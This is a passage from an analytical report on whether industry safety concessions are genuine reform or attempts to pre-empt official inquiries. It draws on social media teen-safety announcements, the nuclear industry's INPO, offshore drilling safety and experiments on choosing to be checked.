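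| Date | Announcement | What followed | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 October 2017 | Facebook promises to label election advertisements | 31 October: first of three hearings on Russian use of social media | 4 |
| 6 April 2018 | Facebook extends the labels to political issues and endorses a bill on online advertising | 10 April: Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, testifies to the Senate | 4 |
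| 27 September 2021 | Facebook pauses Instagram Kids | 30 September: its head of safety testifies to the Senate | 3 |
| 7 December 2021 | Instagram launches "Take a Break" reminders | 8 December: Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, testifies to the Senate | 1 |
| 1 March 2023 | TikTok announces a 60-minute default limit for under-18s | 23 March: its chief executive testifies to the House | 22 |
| 25 January 2024 | Meta, Facebook's parent company, tightens limits on messages to teenagers | 31 January: Zuckerberg testifies to the Senate | 6 |
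| 17 September 2024 | Meta launches Instagram Teen Accounts | 18 September: a House committee votes on the Kids Online Safety Act | 1 |
| 8 April 2025 | Meta extends Teen Accounts to Facebook and Messenger | 9 April: a former Meta executive testifies to the Senate | 1 |
| January 2026 | Meta publishes a defence of its record on teenagers | February: Zuckerberg testifies at a trial in Los Angeles | About a month |

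A list like this can mislead, because it includes only the announcements that somebody noticed came just before a hearing. Ma, Geissler and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Social Media Claims regarding Youth Online Safety Features*, collected 352 press releases and safety articles that four companies published between 2019 and 2024. Together, the companies published more than one a week, so some would have come just before a hearing by chance. A proper test would also have to count those that didn't.

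The April 2025 case may be such a coincidence, since the hearing the next day was mainly about Meta's dealings with China. Meta may have been thinking of the Kids Online Safety Act instead. The Star's *Meta expands 'Teen Accounts' to Facebook, Messenger* (2025) reports that some lawmakers were planning to press ahead with the bill.

Companies also usually can't build a feature in response to a hearing, because committees tend to announce hearings only a few weeks ahead. Instagram was already testing "Take a Break" in November 2021. But a company can choose which day to announce a feature.

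Instagram Kids, a planned version of the app for children under 13, was different because Facebook could stop work on it immediately. In May 2021, 44 attorneys general asked the company to abandon the project. Facebook paused it that September, 13 days after the Wall Street Journal reported on the company's research into Instagram's effects on teenage girls.

None of these announcements stopped the hearing or vote that followed. Other announcements may have prevented hearings, which therefore couldn't appear in the table. The companies rarely claimed that a hearing was unnecessary, so most of these cases look more like attempts to head off new laws or to give executives something to say under questioning. Zuckerberg's prepared testimony for the January 2024 hearing cited more than 30 safety controls, according to WHDH's *Big Tech executives to appear at Senate hearing*.

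### Labels on political advertisements

In September 2017, Facebook acknowledged that fake accounts linked to Russia had bought $100,000 of political ads during the 2016 election cycle, ProPublica reported. At the time, only the people an advertiser targeted could see its Facebook ads, so journalists and rival campaigns couldn't check the claims in them.

On 19 October, three senators introduced the Honest Ads Act, which would have required large websites to make the kind of disclosures that broadcasters already had to make. Eight days later, Facebook announced that it would verify who was buying advertisements in federal elections and let anyone see all the advertisements a page was running. Facebook denied that it was trying to ward off Congress, but WHYY's *Facebook vows more transparency over political ads* described the company as under pressure "in advance of hearings".

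The labels appeared in May 2018, and Facebook's Rob Leathern told reporters that they met the October commitments (Facebook, *Q&A on Transparency for Electoral and Issue Ads*, 2018). By then Facebook had gone beyond its original promise by including ads about political issues. Each label linked to a public archive, which Leathern introduced the same day in *Shining a Light on Ads With Political Content* (2018).

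| | Facebook's measures in 2018 | The Honest Ads Act |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Facebook and Instagram only | Any site with at least 50 million monthly American visitors |
| Label | "Paid for by", with a name | A statement of who paid |
| Public record | An archive, kept for seven years | A file on anyone spending over $500 a year, kept for at least four years |
| Audience | Who saw the advertisement, by age, gender and location | Whom the advertiser meant to reach, and how many people saw it |
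| Enforcement | Facebook itself | The Federal Election Commission |

This was a substantial concession, and the archive outlasted the hearings. But Facebook's enforcement was weak at first. In October 2018, reporters from Vice News applied to run advertisements in the names of all 100 US senators, and Facebook approved every one. A law might not have prevented that mistake, but it could have allowed a public agency to penalise Facebook for it.

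The Honest Ads Act never became law. The House passed its main provisions in 2019 and 2021 as part of a much larger elections bill, which failed in the Senate. Facebook's measures probably contributed little to that failure, because Republicans objected to the larger bill for many other reasons.

Meta has been less willing to accept this kind of rule as law. It called the European Union's rules on political advertising unworkable and stopped selling political ads in the EU in October 2025.

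The 2017 hearings also revealed facts that were not in the announcement. Facebook had estimated that 10 million people saw the Russian advertisements, but in written testimony for the hearings it said that as many as 126 million might have seen material from the same Russian operation. Most of this material was ordinary posts that nobody had paid to promote, so labeling advertisements would not have affected them.

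### Testing Instagram's tools

Meta put teenagers into Teen Accounts automatically. The accounts are private by default, limit who can send messages, and mute notifications from 10 pm to 7 am. Teenagers get a notification to leave the app after an hour's use in a day. Users under 16 need a parent's permission to loosen the settings.

The Kids Online Safety Act would have legally required companies to prevent and reduce the harms their designs cause to children. The Senate passed it 91 to 3 in July 2024, and the House committee approved a version the day after Meta's launch, but the full House didn't vote on it before that Congress ended.

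Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, tested Instagram's safety tools in March 2025, and again that summer with Cybersecurity for Democracy, a research group at New York University and Northeastern University. The testers created accounts for imaginary teenagers, parents and strangers, and acted out situations in which each tool was supposed to help. In one test of the protections against bullying, they used one teenage account to send another an abusive message, which arrived without any warning.

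Fairplay's *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025) gives the results. Meta's website listed 53 safety features, and the testers examined 47 of them:

- 8 (17%) worked as advertised, without limitations.
- 9 (19%) worked but had notable limitations.
- 30 (64%) were no longer available or didn't work well enough to protect anyone.

"Take a Break", which Instagram had launched the day before Mosseri's testimony, was in the last group. The testers never received a reminder and couldn't find the option in the settings, although Meta still listed it. The feature had apparently disappeared within four years of its launch.

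The grading was strict. A tool failed if the testers could get round it in less than three minutes, and one that teenagers had to find and switch on themselves couldn't get the top grade. If we count every tool that gave some protection, the share rises to 36%. The testers didn't measure how often real teenagers came to harm. Fairplay, a campaign group, wanted Congress to pass the Kids Online Safety Act, but the university researchers took no position on legislation.

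Meta replied that the report misrepresented its work, according to The Independent. But the testing apparently led Meta to fix at least one problem. In March, adults could message teenagers who didn't follow them, which Meta had said was impossible. By the summer, Meta seemed to have fixed this.

Researchers at the same two universities then tested 86 features on four apps, with support from the Heat Initiative, another campaign group. They found that 51 didn't work as described or were too hard for a child to find and use. The failure rate was 50% at TikTok, 55% at YouTube, 66% at Instagram and 73% at Snapchat, according to Duffy in *More than half of social media child safety features aren't working*.

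Some of this disagreement is about what it means for a feature to work. On Instagram, a teenager can message an adult stranger, who can then reply without restriction. The researchers considered this a serious gap, but Meta said the teenager had chosen to make contact and the feature was working as intended.

Meta also told Duffy that teenagers with Teen Accounts were seeing less sensitive content, having less unwanted contact and spending less time on Instagram at night. Those are the right things to measure, but outsiders can't check the results without Meta's data. Ma and colleagues found that all four companies tended to announce features without giving evidence that the features reduced harm.

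### What the companies' own records added

Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, gave internal documents to the Wall Street Journal and Congress in 2021. On a 2019 slide, the company's researchers had written that Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. Facebook replied that the figure referred only to girls who already had such issues. Even so, the finding was more useful to parents than anything in the announcements about "Take a Break".

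In September 2025, two more former Meta researchers told a Senate subcommittee that the company had suppressed their work on children's safety (Bloomberg Government's *Meta 'Consistently' Ignores Child Safety, Whistleblowers Testify* (2025)). One of them, Cayce Savage, testified that Meta developed safety features when regulators were watching, knew that few people used them, and advertised them as proof of responsibility. Meta denied the researchers' allegations.

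Two months later, plaintiffs suing Meta alleged in newly unsealed court papers that the company had stopped a study in 2020 after people who gave up Facebook for a week reported less depression and anxiety. Meta said the study's method was flawed. In a U.S. Senate letter (2026), senators asked the company whether it had ever halted such research or prevented its publication.

The case against TikTok's time limit is stronger because it draws on the company's own measurements. Kentucky alleged in a lawsuit that TikTok had designed its screen-time controls mainly for public relations, as Ma and colleagues note. According to internal documents that became public in 2024 because of faulty redactions, TikTok had found that the 60-minute limit reduced teenagers' average use from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107. It had also planned to judge the tool by whether media coverage improved public trust.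 Philip Morris had similarly planned to judge its youth smoking programmes by counting bills in state legislatures. TikTok said the documents were outdated and the state had taken them out of context.

In August 2026, Bloomberg reported on TikTok's confidential review of the account of a 16-year-old who killed himself in 2022. TikTok had changed its algorithm so it would stop repeatedly showing people harmful themes, but had withheld the change from a control group of about 10% of users, including him (Reddick, 2026, *Senators press TikTok over withholding of safety features for some users*). Two senators demanded answers about the experiment, which involved 15 million American users (Stanciuc, 2026, *TikTok's safety experiment*).

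The experiment doesn't by itself prove bad faith, because a company needs a control group to find out whether a feature works. The senators made the much more serious accusation that TikTok was testing whether protecting users would reduce its income. Either way, someone reading about a new protection could not have known that one user in ten didn't have it.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board is a different kind of concession because the company gave up some of its decision-making power. Zuckerberg proposed an independent body in 2018, and it began taking cases in October 2020. Meta funds it through a trust so that the company can't simply cut off the money after an unwelcome decision.

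The board can overrule Meta on whether a particular post should stay up, and Meta must obey unless that would break the law. It can also recommend policy changes, which Meta must respond to but can reject. The board is more than a publicity exercise, because it has often overruled Meta and publishes its reasons.

Meta's Oversight Board has no compulsory powers. It can't investigate whether Teen Accounts work, make an engineer testify, or order Meta to hand over research on teenagers. When it reviewed Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump in 2021, it asked the company 46 questions. Facebook refused to answer seven and answered two only in part. Some of those nine were about whether the design of its products had contributed to the attack on the US Capitol.

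Later that year, the Wall Street Journal used leaked documents to reveal the scale of "cross-check", a programme that gave politicians, celebrities and other prominent users special treatment when they broke the rules. Facebook had told the board that the programme affected only a small number of decisions, but it covered at least 5.8 million users in 2020. The board, which learned this from the newspaper, complained that Facebook had not been fully forthcoming.

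Meta probably didn't create the Oversight Board to head off an inquiry. The board mainly addresses the complaint that one company had too much power over speech, which American legislators have little power to regulate because of the First Amendment. Most later investigations were about product design and what Meta knew, which the board had no authority to examine.

### What the states obtained

Twenty-nine states sued Meta in 2023, after an investigation that followed the Wall Street Journal's reports. A trial involving four of them began in Oakland, California, on 18 August 2026. Béjar testified that Meta had consistently put profit ahead of safety. Eight days after the trial began, and before Zuckerberg could testify there, Meta settled with nearly all the states for up to about $17 billion, according to *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay and Chan,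 2026).

The new rules are stricter than those Meta had chosen for itself. Teen Accounts came with a reminder after an hour, which teenagers could snooze for the rest of the day. Under the settlement, the apps will shut teenagers out after two hours a day, and between midnight and 6 am, unless a parent lifts the limit. The settlement also bars Meta from making misleading claims about its safety features (California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026)). Most of the obligations last ten years, and courts can enforce them (JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026)).

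An independent auditor will have access to Meta's staff, data and internal communications, which the Oversight Board never had. But the auditor's recommendations are not binding. The public will get only summaries of the audit reports. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit, told Bansal and Hendrix (2026), in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, that the states must apparently keep the full reports confidential.

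Meta also avoided a verdict by settling, and it admitted no wrongdoing, according to Jackson (2026) in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*. A settlement can therefore end disclosure early, much as a voluntary concession can, although these states had already spent years investigating. Individuals and school districts can still pursue their own cases, and the next federal trial of a school district's claims is due in January 2027, according to the Tech Oversight Project (2026), a campaign group.

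Meta now wants its competitors to accept the same limits, and about $5 billion of the settlement money depends on whether they do. If they accept, Meta's daily limit for teenagers will fall from two hours to one. In September, YouTube refused to join (Hutchinson, 2026, *YouTube refuses to join Meta settlement on teen harms*). Its chief executive, Neal Mohan, said the company had already invested heavily in safety measures for young users.

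## When has an industry's own programme become lasting reform?

The American nuclear industry's safety programme, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), is probably the best example of an industry policing itself. Every company running a commercial nuclear plant in the United States had belonged to it from the start, according to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007). A company that left would struggle to insure its reactors, whereas YouTube could turn down Meta's limits and carry on as before.

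In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny to investigate. The commission wanted the government to prescribe strict standards and the industry to also "set and police its own standards of excellence." The industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) opened in December, two months after the commission reported. The companies had apparently started before the report, since Wallace (2011), a former nuclear executive, says in *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)* that industry leaders formed it in less than six months.

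The inquiry was already under way when the companies made their concession, so they were too late to head it off, although they may have hoped to influence the rules that followed.

### Inspectors, grades and insurers

The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 2010 as a possible model for oil companies. It found that INPO sent about 20 people to inspect each nuclear site every two years. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from power companies for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other companies just for that inspection. They studied the plant's data for two weeks and then spent two weeks on site, where they also watched the operators in simulator exercises. INPO matched industry salaries, which government agencies often can't afford to do, so its inspectors could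 know as much as the people they inspected.

Each plant got a grade from 1 (the best) to 5. Once a year, INPO's president gathered the 26 chief executives in a private room and told them every plant's grade. About 40% of the grades were 1s, and 10% to 15% were 3s or 4s. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it to the others on the spot. A 5 meant the plant shut down, but INPO hadn't given one since the late 1980s. At the dinner for all the guests, INPO congratulated only the plants with a 1.

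Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual company that covers damage to the plants, could see the grades and charged less for plants with good ones. It also required its customers to belong to INPO or show that they had equivalent oversight, and no company had ever chosen the second option.

Embarrassment and insurance weren't always enough. In December 1984, INPO's inspectors began reporting serious problems at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, where some employees were sleeping on the job. INPO sent more inspectors and letters but wasn't satisfied with the company's response. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government regulator, then ordered the plant to shut down. When the company submitted a restart plan, an industry panel convened by INPO condemned it, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988, more than three years after the first reports. The industry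 learned that INPO had real power, but much of that power came from the NRC's ability to close a plant.

### How much credit does INPO deserve?

The industry's performance improved enormously, according to INPO:

| Measure | Early 1980s | 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity produced, as a share of the maximum possible | 63% at a typical plant | Above 91% at the median plant |
| Automatic emergency shutdowns | Six a year at a typical plant | None at most plants |
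| Workers' collective radiation dose | Seven times the 2007 level | One seventh of the 1980s level |
| Industrial accident rate | Seven times the 2007 level | One seventh of the 1980s level |

Researchers could compare chemical companies inside and outside Responsible Care, but every nuclear operator joined INPO, so there are no non-members to compare. The NRC was also inspecting the same plants, and INPO acknowledges that new steam generators helped. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), Place, speaking for INPO, gives most of the credit to the power companies' own teams.

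The owners also had a strong financial reason to improve. A plant that raises its output from 63% to 91% of the maximum has 44% more electricity to sell, and an emergency shutdown costs money even when no one is in danger. INPO may have succeeded partly because the improvements it asked for would pay for themselves.

These figures are also weak evidence about the risk of a catastrophe. Wallace counts 400 reactor-years without a major event in the United States before Three Mile Island. By 2010, American reactors had run for roughly another 3,000 reactor-years, about 7.5 times as long, without a second accident like it. If the risk per reactor-year had never changed, the chance that the second gap would be at least 7.5 times as long as the first would be 1/(1 + 7.5), or about 12%. So the reactors probably became safer, but luck could also explain the record.

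INPO missed at least one serious problem, even though safety culture was supposed to be its speciality. In 2002, when INPO had been inspecting nuclear plants for about two decades, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that corrosion had eaten deep into the lid of the reactor vessel. INPO blamed the plant's safety culture, among other things, and made every American plant review its own.

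### The secret grades

People who live near a nuclear plant can't find out whether INPO rated it a 1 or a 4. INPO gives the results only to the companies' chief executives and site managers, and removes the plant's name when it shares lessons with the rest of the industry. Members also try to keep INPO's documents out of lawsuits. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, has criticised INPO for inspecting some plants too gently and questioned whether it can be impartial when the industry pays for it.

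There is a good argument for the secrecy. Engineers are more likely to admit a mistake if it won't appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit, and an executive may speak more frankly in a room full of peers. But secrecy also means the public has to judge INPO by its results, which take decades to become clear when disasters are rare.

The NRC makes the secrecy easier to accept. INPO tells the NRC when it finds serious problems at a plant, and encourages plants to let the NRC read their evaluations. The NRC also has its own inspectors, so it doesn't have to rely on INPO's. If the grades were secret and there were no such regulator, the public would have little more than the industry's word to rely on.

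### The oil industry's version

On 20 April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers, and more than four million barrels of oil escaped into the Gulf of Mexico. President Obama set up a national commission to investigate a month later. It had no subpoena power, so its chief counsel had to persuade the companies to cooperate.

The American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's main lobby group, argued for years that voluntary safety practices were enough. In 1993 it developed a recommended system for managing safety, but it later resisted the US government's attempts to make such systems compulsory. The government made them compulsory in October 2010, almost two decades after Britain adopted a similar approach.

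The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling recommended that the oil companies create a safety institute modelled on the nuclear industry's INPO, with audits, rewards and sanctions. An outsider would evaluate it after five years, and if it was working, the regulator might make membership compulsory. The commission insisted that the institute be separate from the American Petroleum Institute (API), because a lobby group with a record of opposing safety rules would have no credibility policing safety, but the industry set up its Center for Offshore Safety inside API.

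API also disputed the commission's diagnosis. It argued that a single incident should not cast doubt on the whole industry, according to Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*. The nuclear companies had started from the opposite view, that an accident at one plant threatened them all.

Copying INPO exactly would have been hard. The nuclear industry had 26 companies at 66 fixed sites, whereas the Gulf had about 75 well operators, 17 drilling contractors and more than 1,000 other contractors, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Report calls for independent offshore oil and gas safety organization* (2016). Rigs also move, and their owners worry about revealing their technology to competitors. But fragmentation isn't a complete excuse. Before Three Mile Island, nuclear companies had also kept to themselves, and officials later compared them to islands and independent baronies.

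In 2016, a committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, called the new centre a strong step forward but "not independent" of API's advocacy (National Academies' *Beyond Compliance*). It also found that the cost of membership kept some companies out. The committee wanted a single independent organisation that every company working offshore would have to join.

That still hasn't happened. The centre's members accounted for 78% of offshore oil and gas activity in 2024, according to the blog Bud's Offshore Energy, which credits the centre with improving safety management and sharing lessons. But the blog points out that the centre's performance reviews depend on data that is incomplete and voluntarily reported.

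The centre's first such review, which used members' data from 2013, concluded that the industry was safer than ever (Oil & Gas Journal, *COS report finds US offshore operations safer, can improve*, 2015). Eight years later, another committee's report, the National Academies' *Advancing Understanding of Offshore Oil and Gas Systemic Risk* (2023), agreed that safety had improved, but found that nobody had good enough data to measure the risk of another catastrophe. Relying on its own judgement, the committee rated most aspects of the industry's safety somewhere between "concerning" and "neutral".

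The committee credited the improvement to both industry and government. The companies had developed equipment for capping deepwater wells, and API had updated more than 250 standards and recommended practices. The government had made safety management systems compulsory, written new rules for controlling wells, and created a bureau for offshore safety.

Companies were slow to share data about near misses voluntarily because they feared it would be used against them in court. It took more than a decade for companies representing about 90% of production to share it through a confidential government system. Participation was much higher for failures of safety equipment, which the government had required companies to report since 2016.

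### When companies keep their promises

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, looked beyond any single industry. They used data from 1993 to 2003 on a sample of American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act, and asked when a promise to self-regulate led to better compliance with the law. They found that companies were more likely to keep the promise if:

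- regulators were watching them and their competitors closely;
- they had made it without an explicit threat of punishment.

Companies with a poor record of compliance were significantly less likely to follow through.

This casts doubt on threatening companies as a way to get lasting reforms. A company that makes a promise to escape punishment has less reason to keep it once the threat is gone. But regulators may also threaten the companies they trust least, so some of the broken promises may be due to the kind of company threatened rather than the threat itself.

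Short and Toffel's results are compatible with a reform that begins under pressure, provided that the regulator keeps watching. INPO looks like an exception because the nuclear companies created it when they were badly frightened, but they feared mostly for the industry's future, and no official had offered to drop a penalty in return for INPO. The close inspections also continued after the companies had made their promise.

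*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, a companion study by Toffel and Short, found that regulators reduced their scrutiny of facilities that had committed to police themselves. Those facilities also had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution. Both effects were clear among facilities with clean records, but the researchers found no evidence of either among facilities with worse records. So the regulators seem to have relaxed mainly where it was safe. A politician deciding whether to call off an inquiry usually has less to go on, because the company's record is one of the things the inquiry would examine.

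### What has to be in place

An invented example shows why INPO needed several things at once. Suppose one of 26 nuclear companies can save $10 million a year by neglecting maintenance, but doing so raises its yearly chance of an accident by one percentage point. An accident would cost that company $500 million and each of the other 25 companies $100 million, because the public would turn against them all.

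The careless company expects to lose 1% of $500 million, or $5 million a year, so neglect leaves it $5 million better off. The other companies expect to lose $1 million each, or $25 million in total, so they have a strong reason to stop the neglect. If an accident cost each of them only $1 million, their combined expected loss would be $250,000, and hiring inspectors would hardly be worth it.

Shared exposure gives the other companies a motive to act, but they also have to find out about the neglect. A questionnaire won't reveal it if the careless company fills in the answers. Inspectors need to see the whole plant and know enough to recognise neglect. The other companies also need a penalty that costs the careless one more than $5 million a year, whether through higher premiums, lost insurance or a shutdown. Members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme shared a reputation,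 but the early programme had no outside inspectors and had never expelled anyone.

Offshore drilling companies had some exposure to one another's accidents. After the 2010 spill, the government halted deepwater drilling even for companies that weren't involved in the spill. But the halt was temporary, whereas Wallace counts 100 cancelled nuclear plants and 32 years without a new licence after Three Mile Island. The penalties offshore were also weaker. At the time of the spill, federal law generally capped an offshore company's liability for damages at $75 million, apart from clean-up costs and cases such as gross negligence. Congress considered raising the cap, but the effort stalled after smaller companies said they couldn't afford the insurance.

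Even when the other conditions are in place, a public regulator is still necessary, because companies that police one another may all become complacent together or decide that a problem is too expensive to fix. Devanney, in *Why is INPO far more effective than...*, is scornful of the NRC and credits INPO's effectiveness to a federal law that in effect made nuclear companies insure each other. That law probably did strengthen the companies' motive to police one another, but at Peach Bottom it still took an NRC order to close the plant, even though they had had that motive for years.

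Some electric utilities run both nuclear and coal plants, which allows a useful comparison. After the utilities fought off federal and state rules on toxic coal ash, they followed a voluntary plan for managing it, and the Environmental Protection Agency stepped back. In 2008, an earthen dam in Tennessee owned by the Tennessee Valley Authority gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash and water. The Authority also ran nuclear plants, which INPO and the NRC oversaw. It may have taken less care with coal ash simply because ash is less frightening than a meltdown. Still, the same organisation was working under both systems, and the disaster happened in the one from which the regulator had withdrawn.

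A regulator can also change after a reform has begun. The oil spill commission wanted offshore safety inspectors to be independent of the officials who lease the seabed to oil companies, and the government separated the two groups after the disaster. By August 2026, it had put them back in a single agency, according to MMA's *2020 2025 Performance Measures Data Table* (2026).

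## How can an observer tell reform from preemption?

It took decades to learn that INPO's inspections had probably helped make nuclear plants safer, but a committee chair may have only a week to decide whether to call off a hearing. Her evidence is the company's announcement and its date, the company's record, and whatever the company lets outsiders see.

### Intention, effect and displacement

People who argue about a concession often fail to separate what the company intended, whether the measure works, and whether it displaced an inquiry. These questions can have different answers, and each needs different evidence.

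A company with selfish motives can still do something useful. Chemical companies hoped Responsible Care would forestall regulation, yet it may have prevented some serious accidents. A sincere company can also head off an inquiry. Suppose the deaths at Larkfield, the imaginary nursing-home company, horrify its managers, and they hire more nurses purely to save lives. The committee chair, impressed, cancels the hearings, and the incident logs stay closed. Some concessions don't prevent outside action, whatever the motive, such as the cigarette companies' marketing standards of 2001, which didn't stop the tobacco treaty.

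Evidence of intention is mostly in private memos. To find out whether a measure works, an observer needs figures on the harm, preferably with a comparison group. Whether it displaced official action is often the hardest to establish, because that depends on what officials would otherwise have done. Occasionally industry and government are open about the bargain. According to *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality* (Delmas and Montes-Sancho, 2009), German industry associations promised in 1995 to cut carbon dioxide emissions by 20% from their 1990 level by 2005, and the government signalled in return that it would hold off on an energy tax. This shows what the government offered in return for the promise, but not whether the companies meant to keep it.

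The chair cares about Larkfield's intentions mainly because they help her predict whether it will still employ the extra nurses in three years. For that purpose, a concession is a reform if the company will keep to it after the threat has gone, and mere preemption otherwise.

### What timing can show

Critics often point to the date of an announcement. Suppose a company makes 12 safety announcements over several years, and the days just before hearings make up 10% of that period. About one announcement would fall in those windows by chance. If six did, the binomial probability of at least that many by chance would be about 0.05%.

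Luck is therefore a very poor explanation for the timing. Unless something else, such as a scandal, prompted both the hearings and the announcements, the company scheduled its announcements in response to the hearings.

The calculation works only if the 12 announcements are all the company made, or a fair sample of them. If hearing windows covered 10% of days, about 35 of the 352 social media announcements that Ma and colleagues collected would have fallen in them by chance, and a critic who listed only those could make a chance result look like preemption. The critic should also choose the length of the window before looking at the dates, because trying three days, then a week, then a month gives three chances to find a pattern.

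Even a fair count of features released before hearings proves only that companies planned the timing, not that they acted in bad faith. A company with a feature almost ready has every reason to release it before its chief executive faces hostile senators, whether or not the feature is any good.

Pressure in general is also a poor way to tell reform from preemption. Jennifer Nash, who has studied environmental codes, observes that trade associations have imposed them in industries that the public and the government see as unsafe or untrustworthy. An observer who dismissed everything done under pressure would have to dismiss nearly every industry code, and INPO too.

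### Costly signals

The chair can learn more from an act that an insincere company would find too expensive to imitate. Economists call such an act a costly signal.

A concession's total cost matters less than the difference between what it would cost a guilty company and an innocent one. Suppose avoiding the hearings is worth $10 million to Larkfield. It could donate $5 million to research on falls among the elderly. The donation costs the same whether or not its managers ignored warnings, so a guilty company would make it as readily as an innocent one, and the chair learns nothing from it. Opening the incident logs to an outside investigator might cost an innocent company $1 million in staff time, but cost a guilty one $20 million in lawsuits. Only the innocent company would do it, so the chair learns more from it than from the donation, even though it costs an innocent company less.

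Like the donation, the cigarette companies' research fund was something a company could afford whether it honestly doubted the link between smoking and cancer or its own scientists had confirmed it.

The economist Michael Spence developed the theory of signalling in markets in the 1970s, and the political scientist James Fearon later adapted it to threats between states. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, extends Fearon's work by asking when the sender pays and whether the cost depends on what the sender does later. Applied to Larkfield, the four possibilities look like this:

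| | Larkfield pays whatever it does later | The cost depends on whether Larkfield keeps its word |
|---|---|---|
| It pays now | Sunk cost: it buys a new alarm system | Reducible cost: it deposits $5 million and gets the money back if staffing stays up |
| It pays later | Instalment cost: it signs an unbreakable ten-year contract with outside inspectors | Tied hands: it will owe every family a payment if staffing falls |

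Quek also ran experiments on how convincing each kind of signal is. Sunk costs, instalment costs and tied hands improved credibility only when the costs were high, while reducible costs improved it even when they were low. The experiments measured whether people believed the sender, not whether senders kept their word, and the theory concerns international politics. Still, a committee could ask for a refundable deposit, and an honest company would lose little by agreeing.

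### People who choose whether to be checked

Letting outsiders check your work seems like a good signal of honesty, since a cheat has more to lose from it than an honest person. Gino, Krupka and Weber (2012), in *License to Cheat*, tested what happens when people can choose whether to be checked. They brought 276 people, in groups of six, into a laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University. Each person had four minutes to find the two numbers that added up to 10 in each of 20 grids, and then reported how many grids they had solved. The experimenters paired people at random and paid $6 to the one with the higher score and $3 to the other, so anyone who won by cheating took money from someone else in the room.

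| Who was checked | Average reported score |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 5.40 |
| Nobody | 9.07 |
| Those who chose it beforehand | 12.20 |
| – people who chose to be checked | 8.43 |
| – people who declined | 14.94 |

People exaggerated more when they could choose whether to be checked than when nobody was checked, even though 42% of those with a choice accepted the check. Even if the cheats declined and the honest people accepted, that wouldn't fully explain the difference. The reports of the 58% who declined would alone have added 8.7 to the overall average. If people had behaved the same way without checks, the other 42% would have had to report only about one grid each to keep that group's average down to 9.07, yet people who accepted checks actually solved more than eight. The three researchers suggest that declining the check gave people a "license to cheat".

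Whether people chose to be checked was also informative. Those who declined reported solving nearly 15 grids each, but they had solved only about three if the people offered a choice were as able on average as those who had to be checked.

When others in the room could see the choice, 52.7% of people accepted the check, compared with 31.5% when it was private. In nine groups, people chose publicly, one after another. If the first person accepted, 80% of the rest did too, compared with 32% if the first person declined. The sample is small, but the first company in an industry to open its files might similarly influence the others.

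The study needs a caveat because Francesca Gino, whose research has come under doubt, helped collect the data at Carnegie Mellon. Behavioral Scientist's *Amid Uncertainty About Francesca Gino's Research* describes a project, prompted by those doubts, to re-examine the papers she wrote with others. In Many Co-Authors' *Living #87* (2023), Krupka writes that she attended every session at Carnegie Mellon and entered the data herself, that nobody had an opportunity to manipulate it, and that the co-authors don't plan to retract the paper. The co-authors had not posted the data publicly.

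A much larger experiment had a more encouraging result. In the study, reported by NUS Business School (2025), researchers asked 34,543 people in nine countries to roll a die and report the number, with higher numbers giving a better chance of a prize. When people could choose to roll on a platform that the researchers monitored, more than 85% did so, and they over-reported less than people who had to roll in private.

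The tasks may explain the difference. Nobody is good or bad at rolling a die, so nobody had a poor performance to hide. In the grid experiment, people who were bad at the task had a reason to avoid the check. Companies that face an inquiry seem more like the people in the grid experiment, because they compete and some have something to hide. But both experiments involved individuals playing for small prizes, while companies have lawyers to advise them before they choose.

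### Seven tests

The theory and the past cases suggest seven questions to ask about a concession:

1. Did the work begin before the threat?
2. Does the measure address the actual complaint?
3. Can outsiders see what an inquiry would have compelled?
4. Is the measure costly and hard to reverse?
5. Does someone the company doesn't control enforce it?
6. Does the company support a binding version?
7. Does the measure survive after the pressure ends?

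If work began before anyone threatened the company, the threat can't have caused it. Some evidence suggests that early effort also predicts results. Delmas and Montes-Sancho studied Climate Challenge, a voluntary programme that American electric utilities set up with the Department of Energy in 1995 to head off climate legislation. Of the 83 participants in the sample, 62 joined early and 21 joined late. The early joiners cut their emissions more than a comparison group of 49 utilities that never joined, while the late joiners did no better than that group. The early joiners had already invested more in controlling air pollution. The late joiners had invested less than even the utilities that never joined, other things being equal.

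But the early joiners were also under more political pressure. Their states' members of Congress had greener voting records, and the companies spent more on cases before regulators. So an early start doesn't prove that a company acted unprompted. Threats also tend to build up slowly, as they did for Australia's banks, so a company can date the start of the threat to whenever makes it look best.

A company that wants to solve a problem usually addresses it directly, so a measure that doesn't match the complaint is a warning sign of preemption. The banks' plan did not address fees charged for no service. A measure that does match is weaker evidence of reform, because the public may be complaining about the wrong thing. Facebook's labels addressed the complaint about Russian advertisements, but most of the Russian material was ordinary posts.

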